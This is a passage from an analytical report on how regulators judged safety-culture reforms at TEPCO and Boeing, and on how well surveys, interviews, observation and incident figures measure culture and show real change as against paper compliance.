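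TEPCO still needed local consent. Niigata's governor gave his approval in November 2025, and TEPCO restarted Unit 6 in January 2026, almost 14 years after it last ran, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

Security lapses came to light within months. In July the NRA was investigating how TEPCO handled confidential anti-terrorism documents. La Tercera's *Autoridad de Regulación Nuclear de Japón detecta “fallos de seguridad”* reports that an employee had been copying such documents at the company's headquarters and at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa since 2020, and had shared some of the contents with 16 colleagues. In November Niigata Prefecture complained to TEPCO about a series of security failures at the plant. 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から* (2026) reports that in one case somebody used a colleague's ID card to leave a controlled area, and that a gate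 there had been faulty since about 2016.

The dates of the incidents matter more than their number, because both the copying and the trouble with the gate began before the ban and apparently went undetected through 4,268 hours of extra inspection. The misuse of an ID card also repeats one of the failings that led to the ban. If staff had grown used to working around a bad gate, that would be the kind of assumption Schein describes, and TEPCO's programme would have left it in place.

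None of this shows that security is as poor as in 2021. TEPCO discovered the shared folders of documents itself, as a company with a better culture should, and using the wrong card to leave is less alarming than using it to enter. But the NRA's finding in 2023 now looks like a judgement about only the defects it knew of. Niigata has asked TEPCO to look for organisational causes and the NRA to be strict. The NRA still has some leverage, because TEPCO also wants to restart Unit 7 and must first meet anti-terrorism requirements there. UA.News' *TEPCO delays reactor restart at world’s largest nuclear plant* reports that a problem with the strength of a concrete structure has put the planned date of August 2029 in doubt.

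### Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited how fast Boeing's factories could grow, but did not shut them. Boeing had reached a settlement with the Justice Department in 2021 over the crashes of two 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max 9 in flight. By May, Fortune (2024) was reporting that Boeing's latest problems could expose it to prosecution over the earlier crashes.

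After the blowout, the FAA capped production of the 737 Max at 38 aircraft a month. It would raise the cap only if Boeing resolved the quality control problems the FAA had uncovered, according to Runway Girl Network (2025). An FAA-convened panel of independent experts then reported shortcomings in Boeing's safety culture. In late February, FAA administrator Mike Whitaker gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, according to another Fortune article (2024).

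Boeing presented its Safety and Quality Plan on 30 May and accepted all the panel's recommendations. That day, the FAA (2024) called the plan necessary to "reset the safety culture at Boeing". The FAA appeared to have widened its condition for lifting the cap. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing to Remain Under Close Watch by FAA After Reform Plan* (2024) reports Whitaker as saying that the cap would remain until the FAA was satisfied with Boeing's safety culture reforms. The FAA also kept extra inspectors in the factories and insisted on approving each aircraft itself.

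The plan came with six indicators. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FAA will not allow Boeing to boost 737 MAX production yet* describes them as covering six "safety-focused production areas", and they include employee proficiency, hours of rework and supplier shortages. Boeing also publishes other figures that relate more closely to culture.

| Measure | What it mostly shows | How it could mislead |
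|---|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Production quality: whether workers have the skills for their jobs | A skilled worker may still be afraid to stop the line |
| Rework hours per aircraft | Production quality: how much work Boeing has to do again | The figure also falls if inspectors miss faults or let them pass |
| Supplier shortages | Production quality: whether parts arrive on time | A shortage tests culture only if managers are tempted to build around it |
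| "Traveled work", or jobs that move down the line unfinished | Production quality, and partly whether managers will wait | The figure also improves when parts arrive on time |
| Reports to Speak Up, Boeing's system for employees' concerns | Culture: willingness to report | Numbers may rise because of publicity or because more is going wrong |
| Checks on whether an aircraft is ready to move to the next position | Culture, if Boeing counts how often managers hold an aircraft back | The number of checks is only an output |

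The production indicators are useful because they measure outcomes, Boeing can compare them from month to month, and poor work on an aircraft is a safety problem whatever its cause. A better culture should eventually improve them, but so would new tools, a reliable supplier or a slower line. Better results therefore cannot show by themselves that Boeing has changed how it treats employees who report bad news.

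Boeing said that submissions to its Speak Up reporting system rose by 220 per cent between 2023 and 2024 (China Daily, 2025). It had made the system more confidential and begun to update people on their reports. The rise is encouraging, but widespread public discussion of Boeing's quality in 2024 may also have contributed to it, and the total does not show how many reports led to a repair.

Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* also reports that the company had assessed more than 10,000 production line moves for hazards and halved traveled work on the 737 at rollout since March 2024. The first figure would be a strong test of culture if Boeing also published how many aircraft its managers held back and how often they did so when a delivery was already late.

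Boeing asked to build more aircraft as the indicators improved. In September 2025 its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, hoped to reach 42 aircraft a month by the end of the year. In May 2026 he announced a successful "capstone review" with the FAA and a move to 47. Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) quotes him calling the key performance indicators "very positive". If the FAA based its decision on those indicators, it judged production instead of the safety culture it had promised to judge. It may have weighed other evidence, such as its inspectors' observations, but Boeing's announcement gives the public little reason to think that anyone measured the culture.

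The higher rate has been hard to sustain. In September Ortberg said that Boeing was building at 47 a month but was "not stable yet", according to CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9* (2026). Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes this to slow wing production. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026) reports that by late October Boeing had postponed a stable rate of 47 until 2027, planned to reach 52 in the second half of that year, and expected to miss its 2026 target of 500 deliveries from the 737 programme. It also reports Ortberg's claim that rework in final assembly had improved by 40 per cent since the start of 2025.

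Boeing admitted the delay to its investors and did not rush to the next production rate, as the FAA would want. This is weak evidence about its culture, though, because Boeing cannot deliver aircraft without wings and so may have had little choice.

### What counted as enough

The three regulators accepted quite different evidence in the four cases, and the NRC asked for different evidence at each of its two plants.

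| Case | Restriction | Time until permission | Main evidence that the regulator cited | Special checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone Unit 3 | No restart without a vote of the commissioners | 20 months from the order on employee concerns | Working channels for concerns, interviews and Little Harbor's grades | Little Harbor stayed for at least seven months |
| Davis-Besse | No restart without NRC approval | 24 months | A completed restart checklist | Yearly outside assessments for five years |
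| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | No movement of fuel | 32 months | Extra inspections of security | The NRA continued to inspect |
| Boeing 737 | A monthly production cap | 28 months to the review for 47 a month | Production indicators, by Boeing's account | Boeing plans a further increase to 52 |

Each of these permissions came in less than three years, the shortest time in which Finkelstein thought Crown could embed a change of culture. Whatever their public statements implied, the regulators were therefore deciding whether the company had made enough progress to be trusted under supervision. This is a reasonable test if the supervision lasts. The NRC came closest to admitting that it was using this test at Davis-Besse, where it ordered five years of checks because it could not yet know whether the improvement would last.

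The regulators also did not work from a common standard. The NRC (1997) considered a list of standard responses to plants where employees were afraid to raise concerns, such as ordering an independent survey with regular follow-ups or setting up an independent oversight group. These remedies do not specify how good the survey results have to be.

Safety culture is also hard to test in a shut plant, because it shows when safety conflicts with output. While a reactor is closed, nobody can be tempted to keep it running with a doubtful valve. Workers still face some pressure, since raising a concern may delay the restart, and this is partly why the disputes at Millstone in 1997 were informative. But the usual conflict returns only when the plant is earning revenue again. A production cap is better in this respect. Boeing kept building and selling aircraft under its cap, so the FAA could watch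 how it behaved at 38 a month before allowing more.

A regulator can lose most of its leverage when it gives a company permission to operate. Before a restart, the company will agree to almost anything. Afterwards, the regulator has to justify closing a working plant, with the loss of electricity and jobs, and a few worrying survey answers will not be enough. Granting permission in stages avoids some of this problem. The FAA can refuse the next increase without taking anything away, much as APRA kept half of Commonwealth Bank's extra capital requirement in place until later.

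A production cap also has to be low enough to restrict output. In May 2024 analysts believed that Boeing was building fewer aircraft than the FAA allowed, so the cap probably had little effect then. It began to limit production only as the factories recovered. That timing has some merit, because a manufacturer is most tempted to hurry when it is recovering.

Business pressure was clearest in Japan. Restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was integral to TEPCO's plan to restore its business after Fukushima, according to Kyodo News, and DW's *Japan allows world's biggest nuclear plant to restart* (2023) cites high operating costs as a reason the company wanted to restart. In February 2025 the government also adopted an energy plan that called for maximum use of existing nuclear plants, partly because it expected data centres to need more power. The 737 Max was vital to Boeing's finances, and delayed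 deliveries were one reason the company expected to burn cash in 2024. Northeast was moving to a cheaper organisation at Millstone while the NRC was deciding whether to end oversight.

These pressures explain why the companies wanted permission quickly, but they are not evidence that any regulator lowered its standard. The NRA kept its ban in place for 32 months despite them. The greater risk comes after approval, because shift managers then face the same pressures when deciding whether to report a faulty gate or whether to hold back an unfinished aircraft.

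## How well do surveys, interviews and incident figures measure safety culture?

Regulators judged Crown, Millstone and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa using staff surveys, interviews, direct observation, rating scales and counts of incidents. Researchers have studied surveys the most, mainly by asking whether workplaces with better scores have fewer injuries.

### Climate surveys

In a climate survey, staff read statements such as "my manager would rather lose an hour than take a risk" and mark how far they agree, usually on a five-point scale. Analysts then compare the average score, or the share of favourable answers, across teams or years. A survey costs little and reaches staff on every shift. It measures climate, which is what staff think their managers value, rather than the deeper culture.

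Better safety climate is associated with fewer accidents, but the link is modest. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies. Across 27 samples with 27,639 people, the correlation between a worker's own view of the climate and accidents or injuries was −0.14. Across 13 samples with 421 groups, the correlation between a group's shared view and its accidents was −0.39. Squaring these correlations shows that climate and accidents share about 2 per cent of their variation for individuals and 15 per cent for groups.

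Survey scores probably correlate more closely with accidents for groups than for individuals because one worker's answers depend partly on temperament and their accidents depend heavily on luck. Averaging over a team reduces both effects. This is a good reason to report scores by team, provided the teams are large enough to protect anonymity.

Christian and colleagues found that group climate correlated more strongly with injuries in official and medical records (−0.42) than with injuries that workers reported to the researchers (−0.21). Only two samples of groups used workers' own reports, but the pattern for individuals was similar. These results suggest that the link does not exist only because the same people supplied both sets of answers, as could happen if workers with a grievance both criticised the company and remembered more injuries.

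The direction of cause is harder to establish, because most of these studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted them before. For groups, climate predicted later injuries at −0.24 (11 samples, 448 groups), and earlier injuries predicted climate at −0.29 (10 samples, 251 groups). The difference is well within the margin of error. Staff seem to revise their opinion of a workplace after people get hurt there, and this link is about as strong as the one between their opinion and later injuries.

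That matters for a transformation plan, because a lucky fall in injuries after a bad year can raise the survey scores as well.

Beus and colleagues also found that perceived management commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. Many questionnaires also ask how dangerous the job is, which is a poor measure of safety climate because some jobs, such as roofing, are dangerous even when well managed. Such questions made the link between past injuries and climate look stronger than it was. The 29 questionnaires they examined ranged from three questions to 69, so two companies that both report a "safety climate score" may have measured quite different things.

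Survey scores also go out of date. Their link to injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period after the survey. A survey from the first year of a three-year plan is therefore poor evidence about the third year.

### Snorre A

Most of this research concerns injuries to individual workers, such as falls and cuts. Regulators of oil platforms or reactors worry more about rare disasters, and a good survey score may be only weak evidence that a disaster is unlikely.

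In 2003 researchers surveyed the safety culture on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, and the results were favourable. On 28 November 2004 its operator, Statoil, lost control of a well. Gas bubbled up beneath the platform and at one point came close to an explosive concentration, according to Industriminne Gullfaks' *Code red*. The crew stopped the blowout after nearly half a day by pumping extremely heavy drilling mud into the well. The investigation found poor compliance with governing documents, flawed risk assessments and too little involvement by leaders.

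In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. The investigators described the platform very differently from how its workers had described it a year earlier, and Antonsen concluded that such surveys have little predictive value.

This striking case covers only one platform, and the comparison was possible only because that platform had a blowout. To learn how well good scores predict safety, a researcher would also have to count the platforms with equally good scores that had no blowout.

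Some of the survey's findings may also have been accurate. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame a culture of "business performance optimization" for the conditions that led to the blowout, and credit the crew's imagination with preventing a disaster. Workers could reasonably have thought well of their colleagues while knowing little about how managers planned work on a particular well. If so, the survey's error was that it didn't cover this planning. An auditor concerned about major accidents should ask the planners and engineers about their decisions, as well as asking everyone whether colleagues wear their helmets.

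### How much of a change is chance?

Crown's 2023 survey found that 45 per cent of respondents answered unfavourably about speaking up. Suppose that a company starts from the same figure and gets it down to 40 per cent a year later, with 1,000 respondents each time. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample to another, is:

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

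A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed fall:

5 ± (1.96 × 2.2) = 0.7 to 9.3 points

The true fall could therefore be from about 1 point to about 9. The company can say that opinion has probably improved, but not that it has improved by much. For a department with 100 respondents each year, the same measured fall would mean the true change could be anywhere from a rise of 9 points to a fall of 19, so its manager has learned almost nothing about the trend.

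The formula is meant for random samples from a much larger workforce. Sampling error is smaller if nearly everyone answers. But people who refuse to answer are not a random sample, and no formula for sampling error accounts for that.

### The people who stop answering

Imagine a company of 1,000 people. In the first year 800 of them complete the survey and 360 answer unfavourably:

360 ÷ 800 = 45 per cent

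During the next year, 200 of those 360 decide that the survey is pointless or that their manager can identify them. Nobody changes their mind about anything. The other 600 people give the same answers as before:

160 ÷ 600 = 27 per cent

The board sees an improvement of 18 points. The usual test makes matters worse, because it gives an interval of about 13 to 23 points, so the board will conclude that chance cannot explain the result. The board sees the same result if the 200 leave the company, in which case the workforce has changed, but not because anyone has come to trust its managers.

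The fall in the response rate from 80 to 60 per cent makes the two years' results harder to compare. An auditor can estimate the range for the share of all staff who were not content by assuming first that everyone who did not answer was content, and then that none of them was. The range is 36 to 56 per cent in the first year and 16 to 56 per cent in the second, so the survey cannot rule out that things got worse.

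These are extreme assumptions, and a company can narrow the range. It can publish response rates by team, have an outsider telephone a random sample of the people who did not reply, and interview those who resign. Some surveys track the same people with anonymous codes, which would reveal the departures directly. But in a company where staff already doubt that surveys are confidential, a code on the form may discourage more of them from replying.

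### Interviews and focus groups

A good interviewer asks about specific events instead of opinions. "When did you last stop a job, and what happened next?" is harder to answer with a slogan than "Do you feel able to stop a job?", and the auditor can check the answer against the shift log. Interviews are also the best way to find out why people hold their views. At Crown, the survey showed how many employees doubted that speaking up was safe, and the discussions suggested reasons for their doubts.

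In a focus group, six to ten people discuss the same questions. They remind one another of events and correct each other's accounts, but they also watch what they say, particularly if a supervisor is in the room. This is a weakness, but if workers describe a problem privately and deny it in a group, the auditor has evidence that they are reluctant to discuss it in front of others.

Interviews are misleading when managers choose who takes part or when the interviewer hints at the answer. The wording can also hide important differences between workers. At Millstone, those described as "willing to raise concerns" included workers who might have trusted only the government.

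A small sample can also miss a problem confined to one crew. Suppose the chemical plant from earlier sections has 300 workers, and one crew of 12 is afraid of its supervisor. If the auditor interviews 20 workers chosen at random, there is about a 43 per cent chance that none of them is from that crew. The auditor can avoid this by choosing at least two people from each crew.

### Watching people work

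Observers sit in on shift handovers and planning meetings, or follow a crew through a job. They may see things that no employee would think to mention, such as a second engineer signing a form without looking up. They also don't have to rely on how people describe themselves.

Some evidence suggests that climate surveys agree with outside assessments of behaviour. In three samples covering 93 groups, Christian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between group climate and safety behaviour as measured by observers or records. The link with accidents is far weaker, as expected, because accidents also require bad luck. But 93 groups is a small number, and no one's licence depends on the results of ordinary research.

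Even when people have got used to an observer and stopped taking extra care, a short visit may miss the moments that matter. If a plant faces a real conflict between safety and production about once a month, an auditor on a three-day visit has roughly a one in ten chance of being there when it happens. It makes more sense to visit when the pressure is highest, such as at the end of a maintenance shutdown, and to rely for the rest of the year on records from the plant's gate log and control system, which run every night.

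An observer also has to understand the work. A technician who skips a step may be careless, or may know that the step does not apply to this machine. The observer should tell the technician afterwards what they saw and ask for an explanation before recording a violation.

### Maturity ladders

A maturity scale assigns an organisation to one of several levels. A common version has five levels, running from pathological through reactive, calculative and proactive to generative. Assessors may choose the level themselves or ask staff to choose the description that best fits their workplace. The descriptions show a board what a better organisation might look like, which an average score of 3.8 out of 5 does not. Using the scale also means assuming that organisations move up steadily and that the top level is the safest.

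Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, tested a ladder-based assessment on a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. Respondents were given 28 sets of five descriptions. One set ranged from the view that accidents benefit safety in the end to the view that they show which employees cannot do their jobs. The researchers shuffled the order and tried to word the descriptions neutrally, so that the "best" answer was not obvious. Of the squadron's 76 pilots and crew members, 31 replied, and on most subjects they placed the squadron high on the ladder.

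A few weeks later, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing after a training mission. The co-pilot had noticed the post but did not mention it, and the crew did not discuss the pilot's decision to taxi straight on. A similar accident had happened three years earlier. The researchers placed the official investigation's findings on the ladder. On awareness of one's own limitations, most respondents had chosen one of the top two rungs for every question, but the researchers put nine of the investigation's 11 findings on the bottom rung.

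The paper's title claims too much, because one accident cannot establish that good assessments predict bad outcomes. The researchers also decided for themselves which rung each finding belonged on, and they placed a crew member's distraction by a flapping tent on the lowest, although people get distracted in even the best organisations. The investigation also covered one crew on one flight, while the survey covered the squadron's usual habits.

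The findings on empowerment are more useful. The crew thought the parking space chosen by a ground marshaller was too small, so they taxied to another without his help. Refusing an unsafe instruction is the kind of independence that earns a higher rung on the ladder, but here it left the crew without someone who could have warned them about the post. A high rung may reflect how much freedom people have, but not whether they use it well.

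### Incident figures

Incident figures count the injuries and accidents that safety culture is supposed to prevent. They are useful when events are frequent and someone other than the workforce records them, but many figures don't meet both conditions.

Reporting comes first. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office suggesting that employees may leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons that include fear of discipline and of losing rewards. Fear of discipline is itself a feature of the culture that the auditor is trying to measure. Consider two invented sites of the same size:

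| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual injuries | 60 | 30 |
| Share that workers report | One third | All |
| Injuries on record | 20 | 30 |

Site A has twice as many injuries as the other site but records fewer. If its managers improve the culture, its recorded injuries may triple before they fall, because workers will report more of them. An auditor can check for under-reporting by comparing the injury log with records kept for other purposes, such as first-aid supplies, insurance claims and sick leave. Under-reporting also affects research on surveys. If workers in poor safety climates hide more injuries, the link between climate and injuries is stronger than it appears in official records.

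Serious accidents are difficult to hide, but they are usually too rare to measure. Suppose that a company has had none in the 24 months since its programme began. If accidents occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of two years without one is e^(−2*r*). The highest rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

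e^(−2*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = 3.0 ÷ 2 = 1.5 accidents a year

Two years without a serious accident therefore cannot rule out a rate of three every two years, which would be a terrible record in most industries. A plant that averages one serious accident every ten years has an 82 per cent chance of having none in any given two-year period, even without reform. It would need about 30 years without one to show from accidents alone that its rate was below one in ten years.

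Changes in more frequent events can be detected sooner. If activations of safety devices at the chemical plant fall from 120 a year to 80, a similar calculation puts the 95 per cent interval for the reduction at roughly 12 to 68. One year is enough to show that something has improved, as long as the activations are independent of each other and the plant has not simply produced less. The auditor still has to establish that fewer activations mean a lower risk of disaster, and that depends on which devices activated and why.

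### Combining the instruments

SSM (2009), a report for Sweden's nuclear regulator, found no easy step-by-step model for evaluating organisations whose work is critical to safety. An auditor can still order the methods sensibly, so that each step may show whether the previous one was misleading. At the chemical plant, the auditor could begin with a survey to find out where to look. If the night maintenance crew scores 20 points below everyone else, its members may explain why in interviews, for example by saying that their supervisor restarts the unit before the second check. The auditor can then test that explanation against the gate log.

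The instruments need to have different weaknesses. Surveys and injury reports both depend on workers' willingness to admit problems, so a frightened workforce can produce both excellent survey scores and a low injury rate, and agreement between the two offers little reassurance. Agreement between a survey and the control system's log is stronger evidence, because the log records events even when workers are afraid to report them.

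Averaging conflicting results discards the most useful information. In 2017 *RNNP*, the Norwegian offshore regulator Havtil's programme for tracking risk in the petroleum industry, found that workers' assessments of safety culture and their working environment had worsened and that serious injuries had increased. Yet its indicators of major accident risk had improved. Havtil sent researchers to interview workers, and they found that more workers now worried that recent changes in the industry had unintentionally harmed safety and the working environment. Those fears might have been wrong, but the effects of the changes might not yet have appeared in the accident indicators.

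Antonsen and Boskeljon-Horst's team faced a starker conflict between a favourable assessment and a critical investigation. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, Antonsen favours the investigation because investigators are more thorough and the organisation has a stronger motive to learn the truth. This preference is usually right for the facts of an accident. But investigators know the outcome and concentrate on what failed, so they may mistake an isolated failure for normal practice. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that investigators who blame a poor culture may stop looking for other causes too early.

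Most disagreements have several possible explanations, and the auditor can check some of them fairly quickly.

| Disagreement | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Survey scores rise, but fewer people respond | Critics have stopped answering or left | Contact non-respondents and people who resigned |
| Staff report fewer injuries, but first-aid use is unchanged | Workers are hiding injuries, or the first-aid cases are minor | Compare individual cases with the injury log |
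| Survey scores fall while incident indicators improve | Staff see a new danger, trust the survey more, or resent unrelated changes such as job cuts | Ask for specific examples in interviews |
| Staff describe good practice, but observers see shortcuts | Staff do not notice the habit, or the observer has misunderstood the work | Go through particular episodes with the people involved |

Some measures will still conflict when the regulator has to decide whether a milestone has been met. The company will prefer the most flattering result, so the plan should state in advance which measures must all improve. If it requires improvement in both the survey and the logs, the milestone stays open when only the survey improves.

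## How can an auditor tell real change from paper compliance?

Paper compliance is when a company meets every documented requirement of its plan while its managers make ordinary decisions as they did before. Requiring surveys and logs to improve together makes this harder, but companies learn what counts as improvement on those measures. Some companies deliberately deceive their auditors. Probably more often, the people who write the procedures, collect the evidence and audit it do their jobs honestly but together certify a change that has not happened.

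### Paperwork without deceit

In 1977 the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how an organisation's formal structure can stop matching the way its work is done. Regulators, insurers and customers expect a well-run company to have things such as a safety department and a written policy. These earn the company trust and money, even if they don't improve the work. When they interfere with the work, managers tend to keep the formal structure and let the work carry on separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. People in such organisations also assume good faith and avoid inspecting one another closely.

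Suppose the chemical plant sets up a safety committee because the regulator expects one. The committee recommends longer shutdowns for maintenance. The production manager thanks the committee but keeps the old schedule because a customer's order is due. Nobody has lied to the regulator, since the committee does meet, its minutes are accurate, and the manager sincerely thinks the committee is a good thing.

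Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that people can ignore a rule or follow it without effect. An engineer who signs the restart form without entering the unit is ignoring the rule. Another engineer may follow the rule and walk to the unit every time, but check valves that never fail while the dangerous one is hidden behind a panel. Bromley and Powell thought that ineffective rules were becoming the more common problem, because outside scrutiny makes rules harder to ignore. Ineffective rules are also harder to detect. If an auditor asks only whether engineers follow the procedure, they can truthfully say yes, and the auditor will miss the problem.

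Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why auditors so often stop at that question. A large organisation does too much for an outsider to inspect, so the auditor checks its system of control instead. At the plant, the auditor can confirm that a procedure for inspecting valves exists, that a trained person carries it out and that a manager reviews the results, all without looking at a valve. Provan and Rae (2020), in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, asked Australian inspectors what evidence they relied on when they put this kind of indirect pressure on front-line work. Dekker (2025), in *Now playing*, calls putting appearances ahead of real safety "Safety Theater" and argues that rules meant to ensure compliance often ignore how complicated the work is.

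*Quality Improvement in General Dental Practice*, a study of dentistry in the UK and Germany, gives an everyday example of paper compliance. One dentist described receiving an audit sheet and completing it at the required frequency, "whatever the requirement is". Participants complained openly that nothing happened afterwards, but they still regarded completed audits as the most significant evidence of quality in their practices.

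A transformation plan adds pressure to favour signed forms over less formal evidence, such as an account of an argument on the night shift. The programme office has to close milestones on time, the reviewer needs evidence that will stand up to a challenge, and the board sees a chart on which closed milestones are green.

### What goes wrong in safety audits

*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines 44 major accident reports for passages in which investigators described what a better audit could have achieved, and sorts the shortcomings into nine kinds. Some audits misjudged how serious a threat was or did too little about known problems that were getting worse. Others caused confusion about their purpose or focused on paperwork at the expense of operations. Some were "failing silently": they missed a threat while praising the site's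 performance. This can be worse than having no audit because it reassures managers.

The study collects what investigators believed with hindsight and covers only places that had accidents, so it cannot show how often audits fail or whether a better audit would have prevented any of these accidents. It is more useful as a list of faults that auditors can look for in their own work.

*Audit masquerade*, another study by the same researchers, examined 327 corrective actions that followed audits. The Safety of Work, a podcast that interviewed Hutchinson, describes the link between audits and physical safety improvements as weak. TapRooT's *Do your audits identify critical safety issues?*, a blog post by a company that sells investigation training, relays a figure that appears to come from this study: only about 16 per cent of the 327 actions were strongly connected to the hazard in the audit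 question. TapRooT took the figure from a LinkedIn post, so it is at best a rough guide. For example, an auditor might ask whether a lorry could crush someone in the loading bay and find that the traffic plan is out of date. If the site only updates the plan, lorries and people will still share the bay.

Auditors also find faults in paperwork because paperwork is what they check. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* describes a test of safety checklists on 12 activities at two building projects. The auditors checked 144 items and recorded 44 deviations, of which 40 involved inadequate documentation and four were visible physical conditions. The checklists relied on documents wherever observation and interviews could not settle whether a safeguard was adequate, so the result does not mean that records were the main danger on those sites. But a manager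 trying to improve the score would have started by correcting the documents.

### What a closed milestone is worth

Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance where it is unwarranted. A simple way to detect the problem is to ask how likely the same result would have been if nothing had changed. The auditor can then update the odds that the change is real:

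odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if change is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is only on paper)

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose an auditor begins with even odds. A company that has really changed has a 95 per cent chance of closing a particular milestone, and a company with a good programme office and unchanged habits has a 90 per cent chance. The milestone closes:

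1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) = 1.06, which is a probability of 51 per cent

The auditor then picks a past decision in which safety would have cost the company money, and finds that managers chose safety. The chance of this is 60 per cent if the change is real, because even a careful company sometimes reasonably decides that a risk is acceptable. It is 15 per cent under paper compliance:

1.06 × (0.60 ÷ 0.15) = 4.2, which is a probability of 81 per cent

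The table shows how other findings about a costly decision would have moved the auditor's estimate from the same 51 per cent.

| Finding after the milestone closes | Chance if change is real | Chance under paper compliance | Probability of real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers chose safety in a decision the auditor picked | 60% | 15% | 81% |
| Managers chose output in a decision the auditor picked | 40% | 85% | 33% |
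| Managers chose safety in a decision the company picked | 95% | 80% | 56% |

An example chosen by the company is weak evidence of real change. Almost any company can find one good story in a year, so who chooses the evidence can matter more than how impressive it is.

Adding more closed milestones does not help much either. If an auditor treated each of Crown's 342 completed deliverables as separate evidence and multiplied the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90 for each one, the result would be about 100 million to one in favour of real change. That calculation is wrong because the closures are not independent. The same office prepared all the evidence packages, and if it could close the first 50 without any change in behaviour, it could probably close the rest the same way.

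Stricter closure criteria help. If the reviewer had to inspect repairs and only 40 per cent of companies with paper compliance could pass, one closed milestone would raise the probability of real change from 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and two auditors might disagree about them. Still, an auditor who writes down rough values has to explain why a piece of evidence should count, before spending a month collecting it.

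### Decisions and warnings

The auditor should use operating records to find decisions in which safety conflicted with production, rather than ask the safety department for examples. At the chemical plant, the production schedule shows every restart in the past year when an order was running late. The auditor picks ten at random and reconstructs what people knew at the time, what waiting would have cost, who decided, and how that person fared afterwards. The auditor then does the same for ten restarts from before the programme. If engineers held up two of the earlier restarts and six of the later ones, that is encouraging, particularly where their manager backed them, but with so few cases the difference could still be chance.

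Motives are harder to establish than dates. A manager may say he delayed a restart for safety when he was really waiting for a spare part, so the auditor has to check whether the unit could have run. The schedule also doesn't show the most worrying cases, in which an engineer had a doubt and said nothing.

An auditor can find some of those cases by following a single warning. The auditor starts with a person because the register of reports contains only what somebody wrote down. An operator might recall telling his supervisor that a valve was sticking and might not close in an emergency. The supervisor logged "valve stiff", the maintenance planner entered "routine lubrication", and the board's monthly report listed no overdue safety repairs. Each entry is defensible, but the danger was missing from the first entry onward. The auditor then inspects the valve and asks the operator whether anyone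 told him what came of his warning and whether he lost overtime for giving it.

HSM's *Why safety audits fail* describes audits that find the same problems every year, and reports whose tables of recommended actions have empty columns for responsibility, deadline and sign-off.

One warning is only an anecdote, and asking about it may let managers work out who raised it. Following eight or ten warnings at once, from different crews, reduces both problems but can take weeks. Some of the warnings may be mistaken, and for those the auditor checks whether somebody investigated and gave the worker a proper answer.

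### Visits, ranks and leavers

An auditor can visit unannounced, for example at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, and inspect the unit before reading the files. Choosing in advance what to inspect also helps, because an escort will naturally lead a visitor to the tidy parts of the plant. In *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program*, a study of small American businesses, consultants picked 12 machines at random on each assessment and answered 25 to 35 yes-or-no questions about each one. They assessed safety management separately, using documents and an interview with the owner or a representative. Separate results let an auditor see whether the paperwork is improving faster than the machines.

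On an unannounced visit, the auditor may see only a few minutes of ordinary behaviour, because the guard at the gate can phone the control room and a hazardous site may insist on a safety briefing first. Someone who intends to deceive will also prepare. *Ritualistic exploitation*, a study based on interviews with 23 serious fraud offenders in Australia, found that features of auditing had contributed to their sense of invulnerability. Few plant managers resemble these offenders, but the finding is a good reason for auditors to vary what they check as well as when.

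Comparing accounts across ranks depends less on luck. The auditor asks an operator, a supervisor, the production manager and a director the same question, such as what happened the last time an engineer refused to sign. The auditor interviews them separately and in that order, so that nobody senior can brief the people below. If the director cites the policy, the manager remembers a sensible discussion and the operator remembers an argument, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate. *Twice as likely to die* (Wassenaar, 2024) similarly recommends comparing the work described in documents with what auditors learn from observation, interviews and groups of workers.

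A gap between ranks does not prove dishonesty, since a director cannot know about every argument on a night shift. Agreement can also mislead, as people at every level may think well of a reform mainly because they have heard so much about it. In *Excavating Organizational Assumptions about Cultural Change*, Gosen and Mielly studied how employees and managers at an American university saw the work of a new safety committee between 2014 and 2018. They describe general overestimation as an unintended consequence of the organisation's focus on the committee.

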